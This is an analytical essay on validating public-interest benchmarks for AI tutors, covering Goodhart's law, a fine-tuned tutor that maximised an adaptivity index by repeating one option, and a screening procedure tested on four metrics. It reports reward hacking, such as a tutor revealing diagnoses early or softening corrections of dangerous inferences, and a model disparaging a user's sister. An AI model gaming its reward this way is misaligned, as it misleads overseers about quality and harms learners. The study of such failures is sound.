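Most evidence about a benchmark, including the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, comes from models that nobody trained to do well on it. Training a model to raise its score may produce one unlike any of these. Suppose AI tutors that ask students to explain their steps also tend to teach accurately, because careful developers build in both behaviors. A tutor trained only to ask for explanations could ask for them constantly and teach no better than before. The fourth claim behind a public-interest score, that acting on the score produces more of the benefit, therefore needs evidence from models that developers have trained or chosen using the score.

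People usually call this problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on building benchmarks, lists four versions of the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. A metric that rewards tutors for giving hints could suffer from all of them:

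- Regressional: the top score is partly luck. If 70% of the variance in scores is real, a tutor that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true score only 1.4 above.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary tutors fails at the extreme. More hints may go with better teaching up to a point, but a tutor that never gives an answer could leave students stuck.
- Causal: hints and learning may both result from careful development, so adding hints alone changes nothing.
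- Adversarial: a developer exploits the metric on purpose, for instance by training the tutor to phrase answers as hints. Scores on an index of AI companies' transparency jumped after its first release, which Stanford AIMS Lab attributes to companies learning which disclosures counted.

### Scores as training targets

Developers already train AI tutors on scores like these. *PEARL* (2026) turns rubrics from research on learning into a reward. An LLM judge scores each tutoring conversation as a whole, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

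*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many conversations reduces noise in the score but not bias. If the judge favours long answers, a model can raise its score by writing longer ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when training increases the bias term instead of the quality of the answers.

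*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a paper on an AI tutor for groups of medical students, reports that in early experiments the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct one. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections, even after a student had proposed a dangerous medical inference.

Optimising for a score doesn't always make it misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared two sets of estimates of models' capabilities, one from benchmarks whose results leading AI companies publish and one from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than when the benchmarks were split at random. This is evidence against the suspicion that companies' published results are mostly inflated. But publishing a result is only a rough sign that a company trained for that benchmark,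 and these benchmarks test capabilities, which are useful in themselves.

School tests offer a longer record. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared American states' own tests, which have consequences for schools, with a national test that has much lower stakes. Between 2009 and 2024, state results improved more than national results, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Teaching to the test could explain the gap, but so could differences in what the tests cover. States that gained more on one test still tended to gain more on the other, so even if pressure on schools inflated the state scores, they still held a good deal of information about which states improved more.

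### Whether consequences are part of validity

Messick treats a test's intended consequences as predictions in the construct's network. If a school adopts a test to improve teaching, whether teaching improves is part of the evidence about the test's validity.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to combining the question of what test scores mean with the question of whether people should use them for a particular purpose. Suppose a state makes a biology exam a condition of graduating, and more students drop out. That may be a good reason to change the rule, but it has no bearing on whether the exam measures knowledge of biology. Similarly, whether a blood test accurately indicates prostate cancer is separate from whether the treatment that follows helps. Cizek wants evidence on both questions but would use the word "validity" only for the first.

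Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that people design tests for a purpose, and that the purpose determines what evidence a test needs. American schools once used IQ tests to place children in special classes. Shepard argues that even if the tests measured intelligence accurately, they were valid for placement only if the special classes taught those children better than ordinary classes would.

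Another of Shepard's examples, from the psychometrician Michael Kane, is an algebra test used to place college students either in a remedial course or directly in calculus. This use assumes that high scorers wouldn't also do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. Sorting students by learning style depends on a similar assumption.

The two sides agree that a school needs both kinds of evidence before it acts on a score, so much of the dispute is about how to define "valid". Shepard's argument for the broad definition is stronger on practical grounds, because the public takes "valid" to mean fit for purpose. A developer could easily read "validated benchmark" as permission to train on it.

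Training on a benchmark also changes the models that the benchmark will score, and a high score may mean something different when a developer has trained the model to get it. The exam and the blood test don't have this problem. A doctor's next decision, for example, doesn't change whether a blood test was accurate. Cizek accepts that testers must review a score's meaning when the population taking the test changes. So even under the narrow definition, designers have to check a benchmark again after developers start training on it.

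### A tutor trained to adapt

In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained a model on a score for teaching and then asked educators whether its teaching had improved. The score, their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, is supposed to measure how well a tutor adapts to the learner's situation.

The tutor first reads an 80- to 120-word description of a learner. The description conveys the subject, what the learner knows, how far they have progressed, how demanding their goal is, and whether they study with guidance, with others or alone. The tutor then plans five activities, making five decisions for each, with four options per decision.

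| Decision point | The four options, in order |
|---|---|
| Content complexity | Basic exposition, structured explanation, analysis, advanced critical work |
| Cognitive task | Forming a first idea of the topic, repeated practice, applying it in context, connecting ideas |
| Support structure | Directive guidance, complementary support, coaching, support for independence |
| Engagement mode | Receiving, manipulating, generating, collaborating |
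| Disciplinary approach | Following procedures, investigating, interpreting and arguing, designing |

The researchers used theories of learning to give each option a score from −1 to 1 under each relevant condition. For example, complementary support scores 0.5 for a novice and 1.0 for someone studying with guidance, so a tutor that chooses it for a guided novice earns the average, 0.75. The index is the average score across all 25 decisions in a plan.

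The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 learner scenarios. It averaged 0.29, compared with about 0.18 for choosing options at random. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the researchers instead fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 scenarios of the kinds Gemini had handled worst. Each training answer contained the highest-scoring option for every decision.

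Thirty-one people with degrees in education rated plans from 1 to 5. They did not know about the index or that anyone had altered the plans. In the first round, they rated Gemini's plans for its 30 lowest-scoring scenarios and its 8 highest-scoring ones. Several weeks later, they rated the fine-tuned Qwen's plans for the same 30 scenarios and Gemini's original plans for the other 8.

| | First round | Second round |
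|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 low-scoring scenarios | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Educators' overall rating, same 30 scenarios | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' overall rating, 8 unchanged plans | 4.39 | 4.51 |

On all five decision points, the index rose while the educators' ratings fell. The ratings of the 8 unchanged plans hardly moved, so the educators had not simply become harsher.

### Why repetition scores best

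At each decision point, the fine-tuned model chose one option and repeated it in all five activities. It did this in every plan, including those for 200 scenarios that were not in its training data.

An invented example shows why the index rewards this. Suppose three levels of help, from most to least, score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for a beginner. A tutor that gives the most help in all five activities averages 0.8. A tutor that gradually withdraws help averages less:

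(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.54

If a plan's score is the average of its options' scores, and those scores stay the same throughout the plan, no sequence can beat repeating the best option, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Scoring each option more accurately would only change which option the tutor repeats.

But each option's score should change over the activities, because a learner who needs a lot of help in the first may need little by the fifth. Suppose that by the third activity, the middle level of help scores 0.8 and the most help scores 0.5. In the last two, the least help scores 0.8 and the most help scores 0.3. Withdrawing help now averages 0.8 over the five activities, and giving the most help every time averages 0.54.

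Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried a correction of this kind. They rescored the plans as if the learner progressed on a fixed schedule, so repetition was usually no longer the best strategy. The fine-tuned model's advantage over the original plans shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse. With faster and slower schedules, the difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.15. The educators must have objected to something that even the revised index missed.

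Averaging also concealed a loss. The fine-tuned model stopped adapting the cognitive task, one of its five decisions, to the learner. It assigned repeated practice to all 200 new learners, whatever they already knew. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on that decision from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

### How far the result can be trusted

The first plans came from Gemini and the later ones from Qwen, so the change of model might explain the lower ratings. To check this, the researchers ran Qwen without fine-tuning. It scored 0.06 on the 30 scenarios, almost the same as Gemini, and its plans were just as varied. Fine-tuning therefore caused the higher index and the repetition. The cause of the lower ratings is less clear, because no educator rated the original Qwen's plans.

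The educators also read a short description of each choice, and fine-tuning had changed these too. The training answers drew on a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the model copied one of them word for word in 748 of 750 descriptions. The new descriptions hardly mentioned the learner, which could have lowered the ratings by itself. Educators complained of repetition in about a fifth to a quarter of their comments on the weakest part of the new plans, but almost never did so for the originals. New plans that drew this complaint had an average rating of 2.2, while the rest averaged 3.2, still far below the original 4.46, so the repetition they mentioned can't explain the whole drop.

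An analysis of Qwen's weights suggests that the model had memorised answers rather than learned to judge what a learner needs. Between 75% and 93% of the change in the weights, measured by squared size, was in the output projection, which is the last step and turns the model's internal state into words.

The researchers also trained versions that each corrected only one of the five decision points and kept the variety in the plans. These recovered at most about a third of the gain in the index, and one scored lower than the original Qwen. The researchers conclude that, in practice, a model can score high only through repetition. This conclusion is too strong, because a version that corrected only one decision point could be expected to gain less anyway.

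Their main conclusion is that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". The logic is sound, since evidence about existing tutors can't show what happens at an extreme none of them has reached. But the experiment illustrates this imperfectly, because the index may not have been valid to begin with. In the first round, educators rated Gemini's lowest- and highest-scoring plans about equally. They gave 90% of all plans a 4 or 5, so their ratings could hardly have agreed with any index. Three of the five decisions also depended on how far the learner had progressed, one of the five conditions, which was nearly impossible to work out from the descriptions.

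Every training answer repeated the best option, so the model learned repetition by copying it rather than by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows what perfect-scoring answers look like and that educators dislike them, but not how quickly a developer's usual training would produce such answers or whether the developer would notice the problem first. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend that designers publish an example of a perfect-scoring answer, which would have exposed this flaw before any training.

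No students used the plans, so the study has no evidence of how well students would learn from them. Educators can be wrong about what helps, as their belief in learning styles shows. Their complaint about repetition is more credible because, in theories of scaffolding, good teaching includes gradually withdrawing help. But students might still have learned as much from the repetitive plans.

### Rewarding what a simulated student learns

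A developer could reward a tutor for what students learn instead of how the tutor behaves. Macina, Kapur and Sachan did this for maths tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), using a small language model as the student. In an earlier method, the student retook the problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in view, so the tutor could raise its reward most easily by telling the student the answer.

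Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, leaving only what the student had written. They rewarded the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a student went from 40% to 70%, the tutor would receive a reward of 0.5. Giving away the solution no longer affected the reward, but a tutor trained on this reward alone still gave it away in 61% of conversations. The researchers therefore added a penalty for giving away the solution and another for factual errors.

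The resulting tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although the reward didn't include this. But after training, the tutor no longer withdrew support by, for example, assigning independent work. Each conversation covered a single problem, and the benefits of working independently come later. The adaptivity index also discouraged withdrawing support, but because it treated the learner as unchanging. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that whether human students would learn more from this tutor is a separate question.

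### What training on the learning-style metric would do

The adaptivity index is based on a sensible idea but measures it poorly. Learners probably do need different help as they progress, so a score that captured this could lead to better tutors. Improving the hypothetical learning-style metric wouldn't help, because it is already accurate and the problem is the mistaken idea behind it.

Nobody has trained a tutor on this metric and measured what students learned, so its effects can only be inferred. The tutor would probably ask about learning styles in nearly every conversation. If students didn't answer, it might guess a style from weak clues, such as a fondness for maps. Models already tend to go along with myths assumed in a user's question, and this training would reward them for it. A tutor would lose marks for telling a student that the label "visual learner" was a poor guide to studying.

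The average effect on learning would probably be small, but it could be negative. In either of the invented schools, a tutor that gave everyone diagrams would match the style of half the students. Training could raise its matching rate to 100% by moving the verbal learners to text. The score would improve by the same amount in both schools, but the average mark would rise by 2.5 in the school with a crossover and fall by 2.5 in the one without.

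To find out, researchers could randomly assign students to use the tutor's pre-training or post-training version, and later test everyone without it. Existing experiments give little reason to run such a trial for matching teaching to learning styles. A trial would be more worthwhile for a behaviour that has already helped students in an experiment, such as giving hints instead of answers, because training could lead the tutor to overuse it.

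## A screening procedure applied to four proposed behaviours

A trial of a tutor trained to match learning styles would take months. A designer can reject the metric without one, because experiments have already failed to support the theory behind it. With a less familiar metric, the designer first has to find out which assumption is weakest. Kane's approach to validation helps with this. People who want to use a score write down every inference and assumption between the test taker's performance and the intended decision. They then check that the argument is complete and coherent, and that each inference is plausible. If the proposed use is vague or depends on a doubtful inference, it isn't valid.

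*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine learning and distinguishes its two parts. The "interpretation or use argument" sets out what someone wants to conclude from a score, and the "validity argument" evaluates the case for concluding it. For the learning-style metric, the first part might contain five inferences:

1. The judge credited the tutor, so the tutor matched its teaching to the student's style in that conversation.
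2. It did this in 190 of 200 conversations, so it usually does it in conversations of this kind.
3. It matches in test conversations, so it will match in a school's lessons.
4. It matches, so its students learn more.
5. Its students learn more, so schools should buy it and developers should train other tutors to match.

Kane wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", which Reynolds quotes when applying the approach to AI. Suppose the chances that the five inferences hold, each given the ones before it, are 95%, 95%, 90%, 10% and 80%. The whole argument then has a 6.5% chance of holding. A perfect judge would raise that chance to 6.8%, while evidence that raised the fourth inference from 10% to 50% would bring it to 32%. Testing the weakest inference first therefore makes sense, although designers often start with the judge because they already have the transcripts.

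### Versions of the approach for AI

Researchers have been adapting these ideas to AI for several years. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) used Kane's approach to examine SQuAD, a test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. SQuAD scores an answer by how many words it shares with the correct one. This scoring method allows only a one-dimensional interpretation of how well a model understands language.

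*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) distinguishes a construct from its "operationalization", the procedure that produces a number for it. One of its examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software was designed to select the patients with the greatest needs, on the assumption that they would benefit most, and it used the cost of a patient's care as the measure of need. But Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their care had cost less. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

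Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence that could expose such a mismatch, including whether scores look plausible, whether they predict other things, and what happens when people use them. They warn that agreement with another unvalidated measure can create false security. For example, two models that both used costs to represent needs would agree. Better data on needs would correct the mismatch but would not test the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, and a public-interest metric depends on a similar assumption.

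In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate four levels of measurement. For a tutoring benchmark, the "background concept" might be adaptive teaching, with all the meanings people attach to it. The "systematized concept" is an explicit definition, such as switching to diagrams when a student reports a visual learning style. The measurement instrument is the judge with its instructions, and the measurement is the resulting score, such as 190 out of 200. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes the definition hard for anyone outside the field to dispute.

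Wallach and colleagues' framework would catch many bad metrics, but it could fail to detect a false theory. One of its tests is whether measurements confirm "known hypotheses" about the concept. If they don't, Wallach and colleagues suspect the definition, the instrument or both. A designer who believed that matching teaching to learning styles was known to improve learning would therefore rewrite the rubric if high-scoring tutors did not produce better marks. Cronbach and Meehl also allowed for the possibility that the theory is wrong.

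Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim someone wants to make and ask whether the evidence supports it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to their framework for policymakers, gives the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The result supports a claim about solving such problems, but expert mathematical reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability, among other things.

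*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework to judge studies of whether AI systems could escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity (agreement with an established standard) because no such standard exists for the constructs it covers. Designers of tutoring benchmarks can't give the same reason for leaving it out, since schools already test what students have learned.

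### Six steps

The procedure below combines Kane's chain of inferences, Wallach and colleagues' separation of definitions from instruments, and Salaudeen and colleagues' focus on claims. The steps, their order and the rules for rejection are a new synthesis, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a working benchmark.

| Step | Evidence required | Reject the metric if | Admit it provisionally if |
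|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the benefit | An outcome for particular people that someone could observe without running the benchmark | The only benefit is the behaviour itself, and nobody has defended it as a value | People agree on the outcome but not on how much it matters |
| 2. State the theory | How the behaviour produces the benefit, for whom, and compared with what | No possible result would count against the theory | The prediction is clear but its limits are not |
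| 3. Search for disconfirming evidence | A search for tests of the prediction, including null results, by someone other than the proposer | Sound tests repeatedly fail to find the predicted result, or find harm | Tests are few, indirect or in conflict |
| 4. Check the measure | The judge agrees with careful human raters, rejects cheap imitations, and notices when researchers change the behaviour on purpose | Raters still disagree after a rewrite, or imitations pass | It works, but only on a narrow range of users and topics |
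| 5. Check outcomes | An experiment that randomly varies this behaviour alone in an AI system and measures the benefit | The behaviour does harm, or the results rule out a worthwhile benefit | The evidence comes from human teachers, whole systems or short-term reports |
| 6. Check behaviour under training | An example of a perfect-scoring answer, then outcomes for people who use a model trained on the score | The score rises but the benefit doesn't | The perfect-scoring answer looks sensible, but nobody has trained a model on the score |

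A metric that fails a step goes no further, while one with a provisional result continues and the designer records the doubt. Jacobs and Wallach would object that validity is a matter of degree. The evidence for validity does come in degrees, but a designer still has to decide whether to include the metric.

The order saves work because the first three steps require only thinking and reading. Suppose a literature search takes 3 days and has a 30% chance of rejecting a metric, while an experiment takes 90 days and has a 50% chance. Screening then takes 66 days on average if the designer searches first (3 + 0.7 × 90) and 91.5 days if the experiment comes first (90 + 0.5 × 3). A designer who already suspects a particular step can start there, as Kane's approach suggests.

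For the measure, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters, using Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a model. The cut-offs are conventions, but none of the four ImpactBench metrics with several reviewers per conversation reached even 0.67.

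Caban points out that raters can also agree perfectly about conversations that are themselves misleading. Caban describes a study of shopping assistants with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers also predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

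*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against choosing outcomes that are easy to score, such as speed, when the question is whether people have become more capable. An AI assistant can make a student's essay more fluent without making the student a better writer.

### When the benefit is a value

Naming the benefit is hard when people value a behaviour for its own sake. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job and a more promising one far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra suggested a way to weigh the two. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model chose for the user. But an adult who asks for a recommendation and gets one has arguably exercised autonomy, and no experiment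 can settle which view is right.

Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue such disputes openly as disputes about values, because the people a system affects can't easily take part when the disagreement is hidden in a formula. Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that benchmarks which prescribe how models ought to behave can entrench one culture's values, so evaluation should reveal a model's values without prescribing them. Johnson's benchmark compares a model's answers with those people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

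A benchmark can describe behaviour without rating it when reasonable people differ, as they do over Terra's recommendation. It could report how often each model makes a direct recommendation under pressure and let readers decide whether they want one that does. But the publisher of a benchmark for parents has to make some judgments, and should state whose values those judgments reflect.

A metric based on a value must still pass the other steps wherever it depends on facts. If its defenders also claim that people who receive recommendations become worse at making decisions, researchers can test that prediction.

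### What to do while the evidence is missing

The procedure's outcome experiments take years, and a harmful behaviour could spread before they finish. Designers can still publish how often the behaviour occurs as soon as they have a reliable judge, without counting it for or against a model.

They need more evidence to count the behaviour in a grade, and more again to recommend the score as a training target. Kane also argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence, and Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard of evidence when the stakes are high. The score also has to be marked as provisional wherever it appears. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that evaluators may state the limits of a result carefully, but those limits may be dropped when the result reaches a public platform. A letter grade on a label has little room for such a caveat, which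 is a reason to exclude provisional metrics from the grade.

A possible harm may be serious enough to penalise before the evidence is in. Let p be the chance that the theory is right, B the good that a penalty would do if it is, and C the damage the penalty would do if it isn't. The penalty is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, a 10% chance that the theory is right is enough. If B and C are equal, the theory has to be more likely right than wrong. This is a reasonable way to think about one severe risk, but it is easy to abuse. People who propose a metric will tend to overestimate B, and a benchmark that admitted hundreds of metrics, each with a 10% chance of being right, would mostly penalise harmless behaviour.

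### Four behaviours compared

| | Matching learning styles | Adjusting to prior knowledge | Requiring an attempt before help | Avoiding pet names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Higher marks without the tutor | Higher marks without the tutor | Higher marks without the tutor | Less emotional dependence on the model |
| Theory | Visual learners learn more from diagrams, verbal learners from text | Beginners need full guidance, advanced students learn more with less | Students learn more from help after trying for themselves | Endearments encourage users to treat a model as a partner |
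| Evidence on the theory | No dependable crossover | Experiments have found a crossover | Mixed | Mostly indirect |
| Measure | Would probably pass | Difficult, because the tutor must work out what the student knows | Simple, but easy to satisfy with an empty attempt | Simple, but the same word means different things in different places |
| Experiment that would settle it | Unnecessary unless a crossover appears | Guidance that adapts to a quiz, compared with fixed guidance | The same help, before or after an attempt | The same model, with and without pet names |
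| Risk under training | More format-switching and no more learning | One level of help for everyone | Withholding help for too long | Dropping the words and keeping the intimacy |
| Result | Rejected at step 3 | Provisional, with the best support | Provisional, for students who know enough to try | Provisional, with the rate published separately |

### Matching learning styles

The metric passes the first two steps easily, because higher marks are a clear benefit and the matching hypothesis makes an unusually clear prediction. It fails the third because decades of experiments have not reliably shown the crossover it needs. A designer who began with the measure would have spent weeks establishing that the judge was accurate, and might then have been reluctant to abandon the metric.

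A supporter who proposed a different benefit, such as enjoyment, would have to start again at the first step. Because the theory is about how students learn, a supporter who argued that AI matches lessons to students more precisely than a printed worksheet does would have to explain why more precise matching should produce a crossover when cruder matching has not.

### Adjusting to prior knowledge

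A metric could reward a tutor for giving more guidance to students who lack the knowledge for a problem and less to students who have it. Like the learning-style metric, it would reward treating students differently, but it has much better support.

The relevant finding is the expertise reversal effect, which Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named in 2003. Beginners tend to learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems unaided, but this advantage shrinks and can reverse as they gain knowledge. Kalyuga and colleagues found this change in experiments with trade apprentices around 2000. The usual explanation is that beginners solving a problem spend most of their attention searching for the next step, and a worked example removes the need to search. More advanced students already know the steps, so following someone else's explanation only distracts them.

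This is the same crossover that Pashler and colleagues required of learning styles, except that the students differ in knowledge rather than style. A tutor can also measure what students know by giving them a few problems, whereas a style questionnaire relies on what students believe about themselves.

A designer cannot tell from the effect exactly what to reward. Much of the research used short lessons in technical subjects, and the point where worked examples stop helping probably varies by topic. The third step still requires a search for experiments that found no reversal, even though the finding is well known.

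The measure is the harder problem. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether language models adapt to what a student has done. They took 75 short episodes in which children solved equations with tutoring software while a parent helped, and had three models suggest what the parent should say next. They then removed one kind of information at a time, such as the student's mistakes or the hints on screen, and checked whether the suggestions changed. If a model adapts to mistakes, deleting them should change its suggestions.

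Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant. Llama3-70B's suggestions changed when the researchers removed the mistakes (p = 0.035). With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 54% chance of at least one significant result even if no model adapts to anything. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

The study also shows that noticing a mistake is different from responding well to it. An automatic classifier approved 47% of Llama3-70B's responses to errors, the lowest figure of the three models. It approved 68% of responses from the much smaller Llama3-8B, the highest figure, though that model sometimes produced gibberish. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is uncertain.

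A benchmark could build on this design by scoring conversations in pairs. Suppose two simulated students are solving 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. One reaches 2x + 4 = 6 without help and asks what to do next. The other reaches the same equation but forgets to divide the 4 when dividing by 2, and writes x + 4 = 3. The tutor passes only if it gives the second student more guidance than the first, and the guidance addresses the mistake. A tutor that gave everyone a full worked example would fail every pair, but it would pass half the conversations if the judge scored each one separately.

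Evidence about human teachers and printed lessons may not transfer to AI. According to Reynolds, AI evidence often comes from separate studies by different people, and the parts may not connect when someone later combines them into an argument. Here, the experiments support the claim that students with different knowledge need different guidance, and the benchmark supports the claim that a tutor varies its guidance according to what a simulated student types. Neither shows that the tutor can tell what a real student knows, which is difficult because real students often say they understand when they don't.

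How far evidence transfers depends on what the theory is about. The expertise reversal effect concerns the learner's knowledge, which is the same whether a teacher or software supplies the worked example. Evidence that students work harder for a teacher they respect would be much less likely to transfer. But an experiment with an AI tutor is still necessary, because a student using one can ask for another explanation at any time and may never have to solve a problem alone. The experiment could give every student the same quiz, then randomly assign them to guidance that adapts to their result or to a fixed level of guidance.

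Until someone runs it, the metric should remain provisional, though the case for it is the strongest of the four. Developers should not train on it yet, since a previous index of adaptation rewarded a tutor for repeating the same choice. Scoring in pairs would stop a tutor from scoring well by giving everyone the same help, but not by guessing each student's level once and never revising the guess. To detect that, the designer would need some longer conversations in which the student improves.

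### Requiring an attempt before help

Many teachers ask students to try a step before hearing it explained. The attempt can reveal what a student has misunderstood, and students who have struggled may pay more attention to the explanation. ImpactBench already has a related metric for whether a model offers users small steps to attempt themselves. Models did this 26.7 percentage points less often with simulated teenagers than with adults, or in about 8 fewer conversations out of 30.

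The evidence on the theory is mixed. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues is a good reason to worry about tutors that just give answers. But students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment did worse when they had to read alone before using the tutor. Research on "productive failure", in which students try to solve a problem before being taught the method, has found benefits for some kinds of material. The expertise reversal effect suggests that complete beginners should often see a worked example first.

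The metric therefore conflicts with adjusting to prior knowledge if it applies to every student. A tutor that showed a beginner a worked example could pass the prior-knowledge metric and fail this one, and a benchmark that added the two scores would partly cancel them out. The theory is more plausible if it applies only to students who have already shown that they know enough to make a sensible attempt. The designer should limit the metric to those students before testing anything.

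A judge can easily see whether the student wrote something before the tutor explained, but will find it harder to decide whether that counts as an attempt. A student can type "idk", and a tutor can say "have a go first" and reveal the answer in the same message. The designer should include both cases among the imitations the judge has to reject. ImpactBench's reviewers agreed very little about scaffolded learning, which suggests the definition needs examples of what the tutor should do after a poor attempt.

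To check outcomes, researchers could give two groups the same explanations and vary only whether students make an attempt first. A week later, both groups would take a test without the tutor. Researchers should also record how many students give up, because averaging only the scores of those who finish could make a frustrating tutor look good.

Training is likely to exaggerate the behaviour. If the metric rewards tutors only for demanding an attempt, a tutor that never helps could get a perfect score. The rule should require the tutor to give useful help once the student has made a reasonable attempt, and to stop insisting on one when the student is clearly stuck.

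### Avoiding pet names

ImpactBench's benchmark on emotional dependence penalises models that call users by pet names or other terms of endearment. The ten models passed this metric in only 8 of 60 conversations (13.3%). However, this result comes from a stress test, and a low pass rate can't show that pet names harm anyone.

The designer should first name the harm. If it is emotional dependence, the theory might be that words like "sweetheart" encourage users to see the model as a partner, rely on it for comfort and spend less time with other people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite several studies that link AI companions with dependence or lower wellbeing. Those studies mostly concern companionship as a whole, which also includes memory, flattery, constant availability and the reasons people sought a companion. The researchers also cite experimental evidence that adolescents trust conversational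 AI more and feel closer to it when it behaves relationally.

This evidence makes the theory plausible, but it can't isolate the effect of pet names. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, a warm tone did not significantly affect whether people wanted to repair a relationship. Those experiments did not measure dependence, so they only give reason for caution about blaming a model's style of speech for the effects of what it says. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same model with or without pet names for several weeks, then compare how much time they spend with others and how they feel when they can't use the model.

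A list of words would catch most pet names, but not all pet names are romantic. A shop assistant in parts of England may call every customer "love", and other varieties of English have their own friendly forms of address. A judge that treats them all as romantic would penalise a model for speaking as its users do. Caban's evidence on dialects is a reason to check this metric with people who use these expressions.

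Branford and Kraft (2026) raise a wider version of this worry about expert screening in *The Benchmark Trap*. They argue that benchmarks reflect their makers' priorities and can marginalise groups of users. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Screening could make this marginalisation worse. ImpactBench invites affected communities to propose metrics, but its form requires empirical citations, and a group whose problems researchers have ignored may have none.

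The people who run the benchmark should therefore search for evidence themselves, and a detailed account of harm from the people affected should be enough for provisional admission. The people affected should also help to name the benefit, write the definition and rate conversations, because a measure made without them can miss harms they would recognise. For example, Wallach and colleagues learned from members of the groups concerned that a measure of demeaning language missed the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

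Affected people know more than outside experts about what hurts them and what they want, but they aren't necessarily better at working out causes. For example, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly, and most teachers believe in learning styles. Testimony from affected people should therefore influence which theories researchers test, but researchers still need to test them.

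Some objections to pet names have nothing to do with dependence. Many parents would not want a chatbot to call a 13-year-old "darling" even if it had no measurable effect. A benchmark for children could penalise pet names as inappropriate, provided that reason is stated. The penalty can do little damage, since a teenager loses almost nothing when a model avoids endearments. An adult who asks a model for a nickname has a stronger claim to one. For adults, the benchmark should report how often models use pet names but leave this out of the grade until there is evidence of harm.

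Training on the metric could remove pet names without changing the rest of the model's relationship with the user. In another ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had not listened to them. Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation". A metric for pet names would not penalise that remark, though the remark seems more likely than "sweetheart" to turn someone away from their sister. After training a model to avoid pet names, a developer should score it again on the benchmark's other 11 negative metrics, which cover behaviours such as expressing love and claiming to understand the user better than anyone else.
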